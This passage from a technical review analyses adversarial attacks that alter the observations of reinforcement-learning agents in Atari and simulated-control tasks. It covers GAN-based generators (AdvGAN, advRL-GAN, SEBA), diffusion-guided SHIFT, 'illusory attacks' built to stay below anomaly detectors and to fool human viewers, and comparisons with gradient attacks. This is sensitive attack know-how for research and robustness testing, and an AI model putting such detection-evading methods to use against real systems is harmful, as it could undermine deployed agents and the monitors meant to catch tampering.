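The first term is large if the generator produces frames that are rare in clean play, but small if it only leaves out some common ones. A generator could therefore show the victim a narrow selection of plausible frames with little penalty. The second term has a minus sign, so it pushes the two populations apart.

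**AdvGAN** uses squared errors for more stable training, following *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016). With a target of 1 for clean images and 0 for altered ones, the losses are

$$L_D = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(D(x) - 1)^2\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(x')^2\right], \qquad L_G = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(D(x') - 1)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ an altered one. The slope of $L_G$ with respect to $D(x')$ is $D(x') - 1$, which is zero only when the output is exactly 1. The logarithmic loss, by contrast, becomes flat over a wide range of scores. Mao and colleagues were mainly concerned with generated images that the discriminator already accepts although they are still far from real ones. The $-\log D$ loss almost ignores these images, while the squared error keeps moving them. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Least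 Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), notes that both logarithmic losses lose their gradient for some generated images.

The squared error solves only part of the problem. In *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) distinguish between a gradient that is too small and one that points in an unhelpful direction. With either a logarithmic or a squared loss, the discriminator's best output for a frame depends only on how common that exact frame is in each population, so it carries no information about where the nearest real frames are. This matters less for an attacker than for someone generating images from noise, because the attacker starts from a real frame and can use a penalty on the size of the perturbation to pull the altered frame back toward it.

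advRL-GAN uses the Wasserstein loss. Zhou and colleagues find that this loss avoids both problems. The discriminator's score can't change faster than the frame does, so a tiny change to a frame can't flip the score from "clean" to "altered". When the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of its score at an altered frame points towards a clean frame. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training this discriminator as fully as possible, because further training makes its gradient more reliable.

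Yu and Sun don't argue for this choice in detail, but an earlier classifier attack that also searched among latent features used the same kind of GAN. The loss suits their attack, which sets no fixed limit on pixel changes, because the Wasserstein distance grows with the size of the alteration. The discriminator therefore acts as an additional penalty on size.

This works only if something limits how fast the score can change. Arjovsky and colleagues limited it by clipping every discriminator weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that the resulting limit depends on the clipping value and the network's architecture, so the score measures the distance multiplied by an unknown factor. In advRL-GAN, that factor would affect how much realism counts relative to the other terms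 of the loss.

Yu and Sun's printed algorithm has no clipping or other step that limits the discriminator's scores, so the discriminator could keep lowering its loss just by scaling them up. The experiments probably included such a step, since Yu and Sun say they built on the Wasserstein GAN, but the paper doesn't describe one.

None of these losses prevents the swap. The best discriminator under the squared loss is again $p/(p+q)$, and the Wasserstein distance between identical populations is zero.

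### Removing the discriminator

All three papers report results from retraining their attack without the discriminator. In the table, a stronger attack has a higher success rate against a classifier, or leaves a policy with a lower score or return. For three of the Atari games, the paper's main text gives only the difference between the results with and without the discriminator.

| Attack and task | With discriminator | Without discriminator |
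|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN, MNIST (success rate) | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| advRL-GAN, Breakout | 38.2 | 44.3 |
| advRL-GAN, Pong | −12.1 | −20.7 |
| advRL-GAN, Chopper Command | 1,767 | 2,033 |
| advRL-GAN, Space Invaders | – | 551 lower |
| advRL-GAN, MsPacman | – | 527 lower |
| advRL-GAN, Qbert | – | 390 higher |
| SEBA, Cheetah Run | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| SEBA, Walker Walk | 35.74 | 22.64 |
| SEBA, Walker Run | 17.09 | 22.44 |
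| SEBA, Reacher Hard | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| SEBA, Hopper Stand | 1.25 | 3.10 |

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN without its discriminator, keeping the attack loss, the hinge loss and the pixel limit of 0.3. The attack success rate was 91.1%, compared with 98.3% with the discriminator. When they also replaced the hinge loss with a plain $L_2$ penalty, the success rate fell to 86.2%. Changing the form of the size penalty therefore made a difference of 4.9 percentage points, not much less than the 7.2 points from the discriminator. The comparison doesn't include a measure of realism.

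Removing advRL-GAN's discriminator made the alterations larger in all six games. The average change per input value became about 4 times as large in Chopper Command, 5 times in Breakout and 19 times in Pong. In Space Invaders it rose by 0.042, more than SEBA's limit for any single pixel. The attack became stronger in Pong, Space Invaders and MsPacman, but weaker in the other three games.

The larger alterations can explain the stronger attacks. In Pong, advRL-GAN without its discriminator changed each number by about 0.003 on average and brought the score to −20.7. FGSM with full access to the victim made changes of the same average size and brought the score to −21. Larger alterations can't explain the results in the other three games, where the alterations grew but the attack got weaker. Training may have been unstable in those games, as it appeared to be when Yu and Sun removed other parts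 of the loss.

When Huang and colleagues removed SEBA's discriminator, they kept its pixel limit, so the alterations still couldn't exceed 8/255. The FID rose from 62.43 to 97.18, but the victims' returns changed little relative to the 718 to 944 they earned without an attack. The largest change in return was on Walker Walk, where the attack was stronger without the discriminator.

On Walker Run the attack was weaker without the discriminator. Both differences are between three and four standard errors if the ten random seeds are independent runs, so they may be more than noise. But it is unclear from the paper whether the seeds cover separate training runs of the attack or only separate tests of one trained generator. If they cover only tests, variation between training runs could easily produce differences of this size. Huang and colleagues conclude that the discriminator mainly affects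 how the frames look and that the shadow critic causes most of the damage, which is consistent with these results.

### Why the experiments disagree

In principle, a generator that has to fool both the victim and the discriminator can't achieve a lower attack loss than the best generator that only has to fool the victim. Any improvement from adding a discriminator must be due to how training works in practice or how well the generator handles new images.

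AdvGAN's discriminator may help the generator by giving it a second source of gradients and by discouraging patterns that work only on the training images. The result of removing the discriminator could also depend on the weights of the remaining loss terms, and Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they readjusted them.

The three experiments also differ in what limits the attack once the discriminator is removed. AdvGAN and SEBA kept their pixel limits, so their results compare attacks with the same maximum change. advRL-GAN had no such limit, so removing the discriminator also let the generator make larger changes, and its results can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of the size of the change.

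SEBA's victims already earned less than 2 points on three of the five tasks with the discriminator, so removing it could hardly make the attack look stronger there. The two Walker tasks left a little more room for a stronger attack, and they gave opposite results.

The discriminator made the alterations smaller in advRL-GAN and lowered the FID in SEBA. Its effect on attack strength was inconsistent, and that effect was small when the attack kept to a strict pixel limit and the victim was a policy.

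### How well do the papers measure realism?

The FID compares two sets of images using an Inception network, which learned its features by classifying photographs. It passes every image through the network, then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting features for each set:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

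The FID is zero if the means and covariances are the same. Like the discriminator, it compares populations, so the two swapped frames of Pong would get a perfect score, and the FID can't detect the main thing the discriminator misses.

SEBA's results suggest that the discriminator lowers FID. The three versions with a discriminator scored between 60.72 and 63.98 on the simulated bodies. Without it, SEBA scored 97.18, close to the 97.55 and 93.04 of PA-AD and OPTIMAL, which Huang and colleagues adapted to use the same generator architecture. SimBA, an attack that tests small changes one at a time by querying the victim, scored 78.05 without a discriminator, so a discriminator isn't the only way to lower FID.

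A score of 62 is harder to interpret. It is far from zero, so the altered frames didn't match the clean ones in these features. But two different samples of clean frames would also score above zero, especially if the samples were small, and the main text gives neither that baseline nor the number of frames. It also reports one FID for all five tasks together, which could hide large differences between them. On Atari, SEBA's score was 81.7.

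The features are a poor fit for the task, because a network trained to recognise animals and household objects in photographs may not produce meaningful features for a simulated stick figure on a plain floor. Small perturbations can also greatly change any such network's internal features without changing what a person sees, so a high FID doesn't prove that the alteration is visible. A low FID doesn't prove that it is invisible either, because changes to a small object such as a ball may have little effect on the features.

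Yu and Sun measure the average pixel change and show pictures of the differences. They criticise earlier attacks for relying on "simple pixel space metrics", so it is a little awkward that they use one to show that their own frames are more natural. They say that the altered frames look the same as the clean ones to people, but neither they nor Huang and colleagues report a human study in the main text. AdvGAN's study with online workers used photographs, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the changes to these frames.

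Another direct test would be to freeze the trained generator and train a new discriminator against it, as Arjovsky and Bottou did with ordinary GANs. If the new discriminator quickly learned to tell clean frames from altered ones, the generator would have learned to fool only the discriminator it trained with. The test would measure whether a machine can detect the attack, not whether a person can see it.

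Even a perfect result on that test would cover only individual observations. The discriminator's loss is an average over separate frames, so reordering the frames leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the generator for a ball that jumps from the top of the screen to the bottom and back at every step, as long as each frame looks plausible by itself.

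## How can false observations be kept consistent over time?

An attacker can keep false observations consistent by choosing each one based on what the victim has already seen and done. Illusory attacks require the whole sequence of observations and actions to be statistically normal. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks whose observations are a few numbers. SHIFT, a 2025 attack that works on images, creates each false frame with a model that has learned how a game continues, but it enforces consistency only loosely.

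### Why realistic frames are not enough

If an attacker flips every frame a Pong player sees top to bottom, each frame still looks real because the game is nearly symmetrical, and the ball still moves in straight lines and bounces properly. But when the victim moves its paddle up, it sees the paddle go down. Checking single frames or the ball's movement would not reveal the attack. To notice it, the victim has to compare what it sees with its own actions.

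A tight perturbation budget mostly keeps false images consistent over time, because the ball stays visible in its true place. It helps less when the observations are physical measurements. For example, the angle and speed of a pole balanced on a cart obey exact equations, so a false reading can conflict with the readings before and after it.

Consistency also requires a generator that has access to its earlier false frames as well as the current observation. The strongest attack on a memoryless victim normally depends only on the current state, but if the false frames have to fit together, each one also depends on the false frames before it.

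### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned consistency into a constraint on the attacker. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under an attack $\nu$. The attacker solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_\nu[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \kappa$$

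where $R$ is the victim's return and $\kappa$ limits how detectable the attack may be. The KL divergence limits how well any statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, even a perfect detector with unlimited data can only guess, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack a perfect illusory attack.

This guarantee covers only the victim's observations and actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim cannot independently observe its true rewards. A Pong agent that could read the real score would detect that it was losing.

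Their simplest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. An unconstrained attacker always shows the victim the wrong state, which lowers the return to 0 but makes the rarer state appear twice as often as it should. The perfect illusory attack always shows the wrong state when the true state is the rarer one, but only half the time when it is the more common one. The victim then sees each state as often as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6. These returns follow if the correct action earns 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one, and a wrong action earns nothing. Choosing at random when to show the wrong state therefore extends the two-frame swap in Pong to frames that aren't equally common, though it harms the victim less than the unconstrained attack does.

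For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks by hand. The attacker uses a symmetry of the task to choose a false starting observation, such as a pole leaning right when the real one leans left. It then computes each later observation by applying the task's normal dynamics to the false state and the victim's latest action. The victim is therefore responding to a simulation, while its actions move the real cart.

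They also trained attacks by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the KL divergence whose weight rises whenever the attack exceeds the limit. The printed objective subtracts this penalty, which would reward detectable attacks, so the sign is probably a misprint. The victims were frozen policies for CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, four control tasks with at most 17 numbers per observation.

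The victims had an anomaly detector trained on clean play and set to a false alarm rate of 3%. It caught Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary and a per-step attack almost every time, but rarely caught the learned illusory attacks. The older attacks did more damage when detection was ignored, but the illusory attacks did the most when flagged episodes counted as zero damage.

The detection rate is low partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted $\kappa$ to this detector's sensitivity in each task. The experiment shows that an attacker can do substantial harm while staying below a known detector's threshold. A more sensitive detector would force the attacker to choose a smaller $\kappa$ and do less harm.

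Ten people also watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They usually found the older attacks suspicious, but judged illusory attacks unsuspicious about as often as normal play. With so few participants, a moderate difference between the two could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why images are harder

To compute the KL divergence, the attacker needs the probability of a whole observed episode under attack. Many different sequences of true states could have produced the same observations, so the calculation has to average over all of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues replace this average with a bound that they estimate from a single sample.

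They also point out that estimating probabilities gets much harder as observations get larger. With $N$ samples of $d$ numbers each, the error of a standard estimator shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$. Halving the error takes about 38 times as much data for 17 numbers, and $2^{1765}$ times as much for one grey Atari frame of 7,056 pixels. A neural network can do far better by exploiting the regularities in images, but this difficulty is why a method that works for balancing a pole on a cart may not work for Atari frames.

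The SHIFT paper says that illusory attacks do not scale to images, but it doesn't include one in its comparisons. The Atari experiments by He et al. may include one. Their PIA baseline limits the distance between attacked observations and normal transitions, which fits the description of a perfect illusory attack. The match isn't certain, because their reference for PIA leads to an unrelated work on learning control. With white-box access, PIA cut returns in Breakout from 356–427 to 28–53. If PIA is an illusory attack, the method can do harm on images, but these returns don't show whether the observations stayed statistically normal.

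### SHIFT: steering a model of the game

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PA-AD, introduced SHIFT in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. SHIFT replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which forms each image by removing noise in steps. Sun and colleagues train the model on clean play to produce the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. The attack has no perturbation budget, so it can add or remove whole objects.

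Three signals guide the image as it forms, and the first is the history. During training, the model sometimes doesn't receive the history, so it learns to predict both a frame that fits the recent past and a frame that merely looks like the game. The attack mixes the two predictions, and a higher weight on the first makes the frame follow more closely from the past.

The second signal is the victim's Q function. At each step, the attack moves the unfinished frame $\tilde s$ in the direction that lowers

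$$Q\big(s_t,\ \pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the true state. This is the critic loss that a generator can minimise during training, but here it acts on a single frame. It is also short-sighted in the same way, so in the example with the ledge SHIFT would force the victim to take L. The paper's derivation uses the logarithm of Q, which isn't defined for the negative values that are common in a losing game of Pong, but the printed algorithm uses Q itself.

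Lowering Q can push the frame away from anything the game would show, and the third signal counteracts this. It comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Sun and colleagues train the autoencoder only on clean frames, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and the attack moves each frame in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error. The autoencoder serves the same purpose as the discriminator, but it doesn't adapt to the attack. Like a single-frame discriminator, it doesn't take the order of frames into account.

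SHIFT trains its diffusion model without the victim and uses the victim only during the attack, whereas an AdvGAN-style generator needs the victim only during training. The next frame depends on the recent frames and actions, regardless of which policy chose them, so one diffusion model per environment can be used against many victims. However, the attacker needs the victim's gradients every time it creates a harmful frame, so in this respect SHIFT is a per-step gradient attack that uses a generative model.

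### Two histories

The attack has two versions, which give the model different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true history. When a simulated car approaches a crossing, for instance, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. SHIFT-I uses the false frames the victim has already seen, so each false frame becomes part of the history for the next. The victim sees an imaginary journey, which can show the car as already past the crossing.

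SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I both reduced an undefended DQN victim's score in Pong from 21 to −21. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, SHIFT-O reduced the score from 34.1 to 1.2 and SHIFT-I reduced it to 12.2. Both versions also worsened the performance of victims with defences.

Sun and colleagues also limited the attack to a quarter of the steps, choosing moments when the victim's best and worst actions differed most in value. The victim's score in Freeway rose to 19.6 under SHIFT-O, as expected from a less frequent attack. Under SHIFT-I it fell to 6.2, so SHIFT-I did more harm than when it attacked at every step. However, SHIFT-I still shows imaginary frames at the other steps to keep the false observations consistent, and only stops using Q to steer them. Much of its harm may therefore come from cutting the victim off from the real game. Running SHIFT-I without Q at any step would test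 this.

### Changed meaning, history and truth

Sun and colleagues define three properties that an attacker might want. The definitions start from valid states, which are the states that some policy could reach in the game. A frame is realistic if it lies close to a valid state.

- **Changed meaning:** the valid state nearest to the false frame is not the true state.
- **Fit with history:** that nearest valid state could follow from the last few frames the victim saw.
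- **Faithfulness:** over the last few steps, the total distance between the frames shown and the true frames stays below a limit.

They argue that every current attack achieves at most two of these. Small pixel changes fit the history and stay close to the truth, but don't change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays fairly close to the truth, but a pedestrian who suddenly disappears doesn't fit the earlier frames. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and fits the false history it has generated, but moves away from the truth, so a single true frame could reveal the attack.

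Sun and colleagues call this conflict a "fundamental *trilemma*", but they don't prove it is unavoidable, and they leave open whether a better attack exists. The definitions seem to allow such an attack, at least briefly. If a new ball in Pong can start in several directions, an attacker could show it starting in the wrong direction and then moving normally. Until the ball reaches a paddle, the false frames would change the meaning, stay consistent with one another, and differ from the true frames by only a few pixels.

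Fit with history is also a much weaker condition than the one for illusory attacks, because it requires each frame only to be possible, not likely. A long series of very improbable events would pass at every step, although a test on the whole episode would flag it. The definition also leaves out the victim's actions, and SHIFT-I withholds the latest action from its model's input to give it more freedom. The victim may then see the result of a move it didn't make, as in the flipped game of Pong.

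### How realistic were the frames in Freeway?

Sun and colleagues recorded four measures while attacking a defended victim. The first is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far brightness has to move to turn one false frame into the next. The other two, SSIM (structural similarity) and LPIPS, compare the false frame with the true one, with LPIPS using a neural network's features. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

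| Attack | Rebuilding error | Wasserstein distance (×1,000) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.589 | 0.237 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

SHIFT has by far the lowest rebuilding error, but it lowers this error directly while creating each frame, so the measure isn't independent. The weakest PGD attack has an error of 3.45, which is probably close to that of an unaltered frame, because a change of 1/255 to every pixel has a total length of only 0.33. If so, SHIFT's frames are easier to rebuild than real ones, which might make them detectable.

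The test without the autoencoder has the same problem. Sun and colleagues plot the reconstruction error with and without the autoencoder's signal and find it clearly lower with the signal, though they report no averages. This confirms that the signal lowers the error it was designed to lower, but showing that the frames became more realistic would require a different detector or human viewers.

The Wasserstein distance doesn't measure whether a movement is possible. A frozen screen would get a perfect score of zero, and a car driving backwards would score the same as one driving forwards. The two versions of SHIFT also differ by less than the variation within each, so the table is little evidence that SHIFT-I fits its history better. SSIM and LPIPS support the claim that SHIFT-O is more faithful. But its frames score as close to the truth as those of the weakest PGD attack, even though SHIFT-O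 can insert an extra car, so these measures are barely sensitive to the changes that matter to the player.

### Time per frame

SHIFT creates a frame in about 0.2 seconds using EDM, a fast type of diffusion model that needs only five denoising steps. With DDPM, the older standard type, a frame took about 5 seconds and the attack was about equally strong. Sun and colleagues describe 0.2 seconds as fast enough for real-time attacks. It may be for slow tasks, but a game running at 60 frames per second shows 12 frames in that time. PGD and PA-AD took about 0.02 seconds per frame with ten gradient steps.

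### Do GAN attacks transfer to reinforcement learning?

Sun and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with any GAN attack. They argue that GAN attacks on image classifiers "do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning" because GANs lack sequential structure, conditioning on a policy and consistency over time. They add that using a GAN to target a policy's return would require substantial changes to the GAN's architecture and losses.

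The part about policies is wrong as a general claim, because advRL-GAN and SEBA both train GANs against policies. In He and colleagues' Pong experiment, advRL-GAN lowered an A3C victim's score to −11.2, close to Yu and Sun's result. But both systems needed new losses and extra networks, so "directly" is fair if it means using AdvGAN unchanged.

Neither advRL-GAN nor SEBA trains its generator to produce frames consistent with the false frames it produced earlier. When the victim's input is a stack of four frames, a discriminator that receives the whole stack can check the movement within it. But consecutive stacks share three frames, and the generator can alter the same frame differently in each stack.

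This is a limitation of these two designs, not of GANs in general. A discriminator could receive a whole sequence of observations and actions instead of a single frame. With an ideal discriminator, the generator would then minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attacked and normal episodes, which is zero exactly when the attack is perfectly illusory. The attacker would not have to estimate the probability of an episode, which is the step that makes illusory attacks hard to apply to images. Training would probably be harder than with single frames, and a discriminator of limited size could still miss inconsistencies.

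### Using the past to do more harm

He and colleagues also make each perturbation depend on earlier ones, but their aim is to lower the victim's return further. Their attack, AAT, has no discriminator, and its loss has no term for consistency between frames. The loss rewards making the victim take a chosen action and penalises the $L_2$ length of the perturbation.

AAT's transformer reads past states, actions and perturbations through three windows covering the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. The short window is meant to help it change the next action, and the long one to help it sustain a plan. The transformer learns from 40,000 recorded episodes in which FGSM, three other attacks and random noise perturbed a policy.

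In Breakout, AAT with white-box access cut the returns of four victims from 356–427 to 6–8. The best other attack on each victim left returns of 6–34. When He and colleagues trained AAT on a substitute policy, the returns were 20–28, compared with 41–48 for advRL-GAN. Their transfer results for some other games are less reliable. In Qbert, the black-box columns repeat the white-box averages, and a later table lists AAT's result against DQN as 599 instead of 51.

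The recordings have to contain reasonably good attacks. In Seaquest, the DQN victim scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT reduced this to 360 when trained on the most harmful recordings and to 367 when trained on moderately harmful ones, but only to 2,326 when trained on random perturbations.

He and colleagues also varied the windows in Hopper, where a lower return means a stronger attack:

| Window lengths (steps) | Victim's return |
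|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 583 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 630 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 236 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 209 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 118 |
| 8, 16, 32 | 109 |

The attack generally gets stronger as the longest window grows. This is surprising, because in theory the best attack on a memoryless victim needs only the current state. Memory could still help in practice for two reasons. Four stacked images may not contain the full state, so older images could add information. Earlier perturbations may also make learning easier by helping AAT identify which of the recorded attacks it is continuing.

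AAT took 1.6 milliseconds per frame in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM and 14.2 for advRL-GAN. These speed figures need checking because the time listed for the standard setting in Hopper is 125 milliseconds in the window experiment but 2.1 in the timing table.

In Pong, one detector caught 45% of AAT's altered observations and 43% of advRL-GAN's, compared with 83% of FGSM's. He and colleagues applied the detector to individual observations, so these rates don't show whether AAT's dependence on the past makes its sequences more plausible.

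## How do trained generators compare with per-step gradient attacks?

An attacker who has the victim's parameters can usually do more damage by computing a fresh gradient at every step than by training a generator. Generators are most useful to an attacker who lacks those parameters. advRL-GAN did at least as well as attacks transferred from a substitute policy. After training, neither advRL-GAN nor SEBA needs access to the victim. SEBA beat every gradient attack in its tests on simulated bodies, but some of those attacks were much weaker than similar ones in other papers.

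### The rival attacks

FGSM and PGD usually push the victim away from its preferred action. The comparisons also include five other attacks that start over on every frame.

C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a perturbation that is both small and harmful. The version that Yu and Sun use minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 + c\,\pi(s+\delta)$$

where the second term is presumably the probability of the action that the victim prefers on the clean frame. A larger $c$ gives more harm and a larger perturbation. This version has no fixed budget.

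Maximal action difference (MAD) and critic-based attacks are per-step versions of two training signals described earlier. MAD rewards any change of action, harmful or not, while a critic-based attack lowers the return that the critic predicts.

SimBA and Square need only the victim's outputs. SimBA tries a small change in a random direction, for instance to one pixel, and keeps it if the output moves the way the attacker wants. Square does the same with square patches at random positions.

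### advRL-GAN against transferred and white-box attacks

Yu and Sun attacked A3C victims and averaged each score over ten trials. The table gives the victim's score, with the best transfer and white-box attack for each game:

| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best transfer attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 44.40 (C&W) | 3.50 (C&W) |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | 19.50 (FGSM) | −21.00 (FGSM) |
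| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,767 | 1,890 (C&W) | 250 (C&W) |

The best white-box attack, which used the victim's gradients, did far more damage than advRL-GAN in all three games. The table leaves out one white-box result, a score of −22.00 in Pong for R-FGSM, which takes a small random step before applying FGSM. That score must be an error, because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

advRL-GAN's lead over the transfer attacks is clear only in Pong. In Breakout the lead is about 6 points, and Yu and Sun don't report how much the scores varied. Scores under attack can vary a great deal in this game. When Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on Breakout, their victim averaged 44 points with a standard deviation of 62. With that much variation, an average over ten games has a standard error of about 20 points, so a 6-point lead could easily be chance. The lead in Chopper Command is also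 small.

The transfer attacks in Pong had almost no effect, leaving scores between 19.50 and 20.90. But their largest perturbation budget was 0.003, less than one brightness level, while advRL-GAN has no limit on how much it can change a single pixel. A larger budget might have let the perturbations transfer.

advRL-GAN compares better with the white-box attacks when the measure is harm for a given average change. In Breakout, white-box R-FGSM changed each input value by 0.00013 on average and left the victim with 41.90 points. advRL-GAN changed each value by 0.000095 and left it with 38.23. This measure favours advRL-GAN, though, because FGSM works under a limit on the largest change and therefore spreads its perturbation over the whole image. A gradient attack with a limit on the total change would concentrate on a few pixels, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, and might do more harm for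 the same average.

### SEBA on simulated bodies and on Atari

Huang and colleagues gave SEBA and its rivals the same budget of 8/255. The table gives the victim's average return over ten seeds:

| Task | No attack | SEBA | SimBA | MAD | Critic-based | PGD | C&W | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.26 | 1.61 | 52.15 | 29.02 | 117.86 | 150.72 | 183.41 | 182.90 |
| Walker Walk | 944.28 | 35.74 | 68.77 | 149.58 | 231.03 | 342.78 | 438.67 | 752.19 |
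| Walker Run | 718.15 | 17.09 | 32.87 | 38.63 | 117.42 | 118.35 | 134.43 | 258.41 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.90 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 26.19 | 213.60 | 232.30 | 332.00 | 870.70 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.60 | 1.25 | 4.86 | 1.32 | 8.50 | 1.85 | 8.22 | 652.10 |

SEBA left the victim with the lowest return on every task, although Hopper Stand was nearly a tie. On that task, the standard deviations for SEBA, MAD and PGD are each three times the mean, as happens when nine of ten results are zero and one isn't. If so, each attack reduced the return to zero on nine seeds, and the ranking depends on each attack's remaining seed, where the victim scored about 12.5 under SEBA, 13.2 under MAD and 18.5 under PGD.

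Huang and colleagues also adapted PA-AD and OPTIMAL to use SEBA's generator architecture. The victim's returns ranged from 25 to 324 under the adapted PA-AD and from 272 to 631 under the adapted OPTIMAL. They attribute these results to the difficulty of learning a perturbation with about 20,000 numbers by trial and error. That explanation fits OPTIMAL, but the original PA-AD learns only the choice of action by trial and error and uses the victim's gradients to compute the pixel changes. The adapted version makes no gradient calls during the attack, so it seems to lack the part that made PA-AD effective on images.

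On Atari, PA-AD was stronger than SEBA in all three games:

| Game | No attack | SEBA | PA-AD | Critic-based | MAD | OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 21 | 32 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | −21 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 982 | 443 | 3,911 | 3,364 | 7,400 |

PA-AD had access to the victim's gradients and used two million victim queries in training, five times as many as SEBA. The victim still won at Pong by an average of 3 points under SEBA's attack.

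### Were the gradient attacks at full strength?

The Pong scores of 14 and 15 for the critic-based attack and MAD are surprisingly high for a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Other researchers brought undefended Pong victims close to −21 with much smaller budgets:

| Experiment | Victim | Attack | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rainbow | Critic-based | 0.031 | 14 |
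| Huang and colleagues | Rainbow | MAD | 0.031 | 15 |
| Tekgul and Marchal | DQN | FGSM | 0.01 | −21.0 |
| Yu and Sun | A3C | FGSM | 0.003 | −21.0 |
| Yu and Sun | A3C | FGSM | 0.001 | −20.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DQN | Preferred action | 0.0002 | −10 |
| Sun and colleagues | DQN | Critic-based | 0.0002 | 14 |
| Sun and colleagues | DQN | MAD | 0.0002 | 15 |

The victims differ, which could explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, according to their Atari results, although their overview of the experiments lists PPO. PA-AD brought the same victim to −21 with the same budget, so that victim was not unusually robust. Rainbow also did badly in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, where Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin used per-frame gradient attacks with a budget of 0.2/255 or less to reduce both DQN and Rainbow to the level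 of random play in Space Invaders. That budget is at most a fortieth of SEBA's, and the attacks altered only the newest frame in the stack.

The choice of objective probably matters more. Lowering the probability of the preferred action worked very well in the other papers, but SEBA's Atari comparison doesn't include that attack. In Sun and colleagues' test with a tiny budget, it brought the score to −10, while MAD and the critic-based attack left the victim winning comfortably, with averages of 14 and 15. SEBA reports the same averages for those two attacks, although its budget was 157 times as large. This could be a coincidence, since the Freeway results differ, but one would expect the larger budget to make both attacks far stronger.

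No single gradient-attack objective is best in every game. In RoadRunner, Sun and colleagues' DQN victim scored 5,765 points under the critic-based attack and 17,012 under the preferred-action attack. In Seaquest, an A2C victim scored 46 points under MAD and 356 under the preferred-action attack. A fair test would compare the generator with the strongest of several gradient attacks on each task.

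Tuning is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues used the best configurations reported in earlier papers, but a configuration that worked on one victim may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the strongest of several versions of Robust Sarsa.

The results on simulated bodies also suggest that PGD was weaker than it could have been. SimBA, which uses no gradients, beat it on four of the five tasks. An attacker with the victim's parameters can do anything an attacker without them can, so PGD's objective or its number of steps must have limited it. SimBA had 400 queries per frame and PGD had 20 gradient calls, but MAD beat PGD on every task with only 11 calls, which suggests that the objective was the limit.

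Gradient attacks may also have a more general difficulty with models trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that these models had smaller input gradients than counterparts trained by supervised learning, and that the direction of attack changed more from one PGD step to the next, so successive steps can partly cancel out. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning policies were generally easier to attack than supervised classifiers. Both findings can hold if harmful perturbations are common but PGD is a poor way to find them.

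Standard software also tends to use simple objectives. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing the robustness of policies, provides FGSM, PGD and JSMA (which changes only the most influential input values). All three increase the policy's loss on the current observation without accounting for later rewards. A generator could therefore outperform them simply because it was trained on a better objective.

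### Which attack is harder to see?

At equal budgets, SEBA's frames were closer to clean frames than those of any other attack tested, as measured by FID (lower is closer). On the simulated bodies, SEBA scored 62, while the gradient attacks and Square scored between 106 and 118. On Atari, SEBA scored 81.7 and PA-AD scored 102.4.

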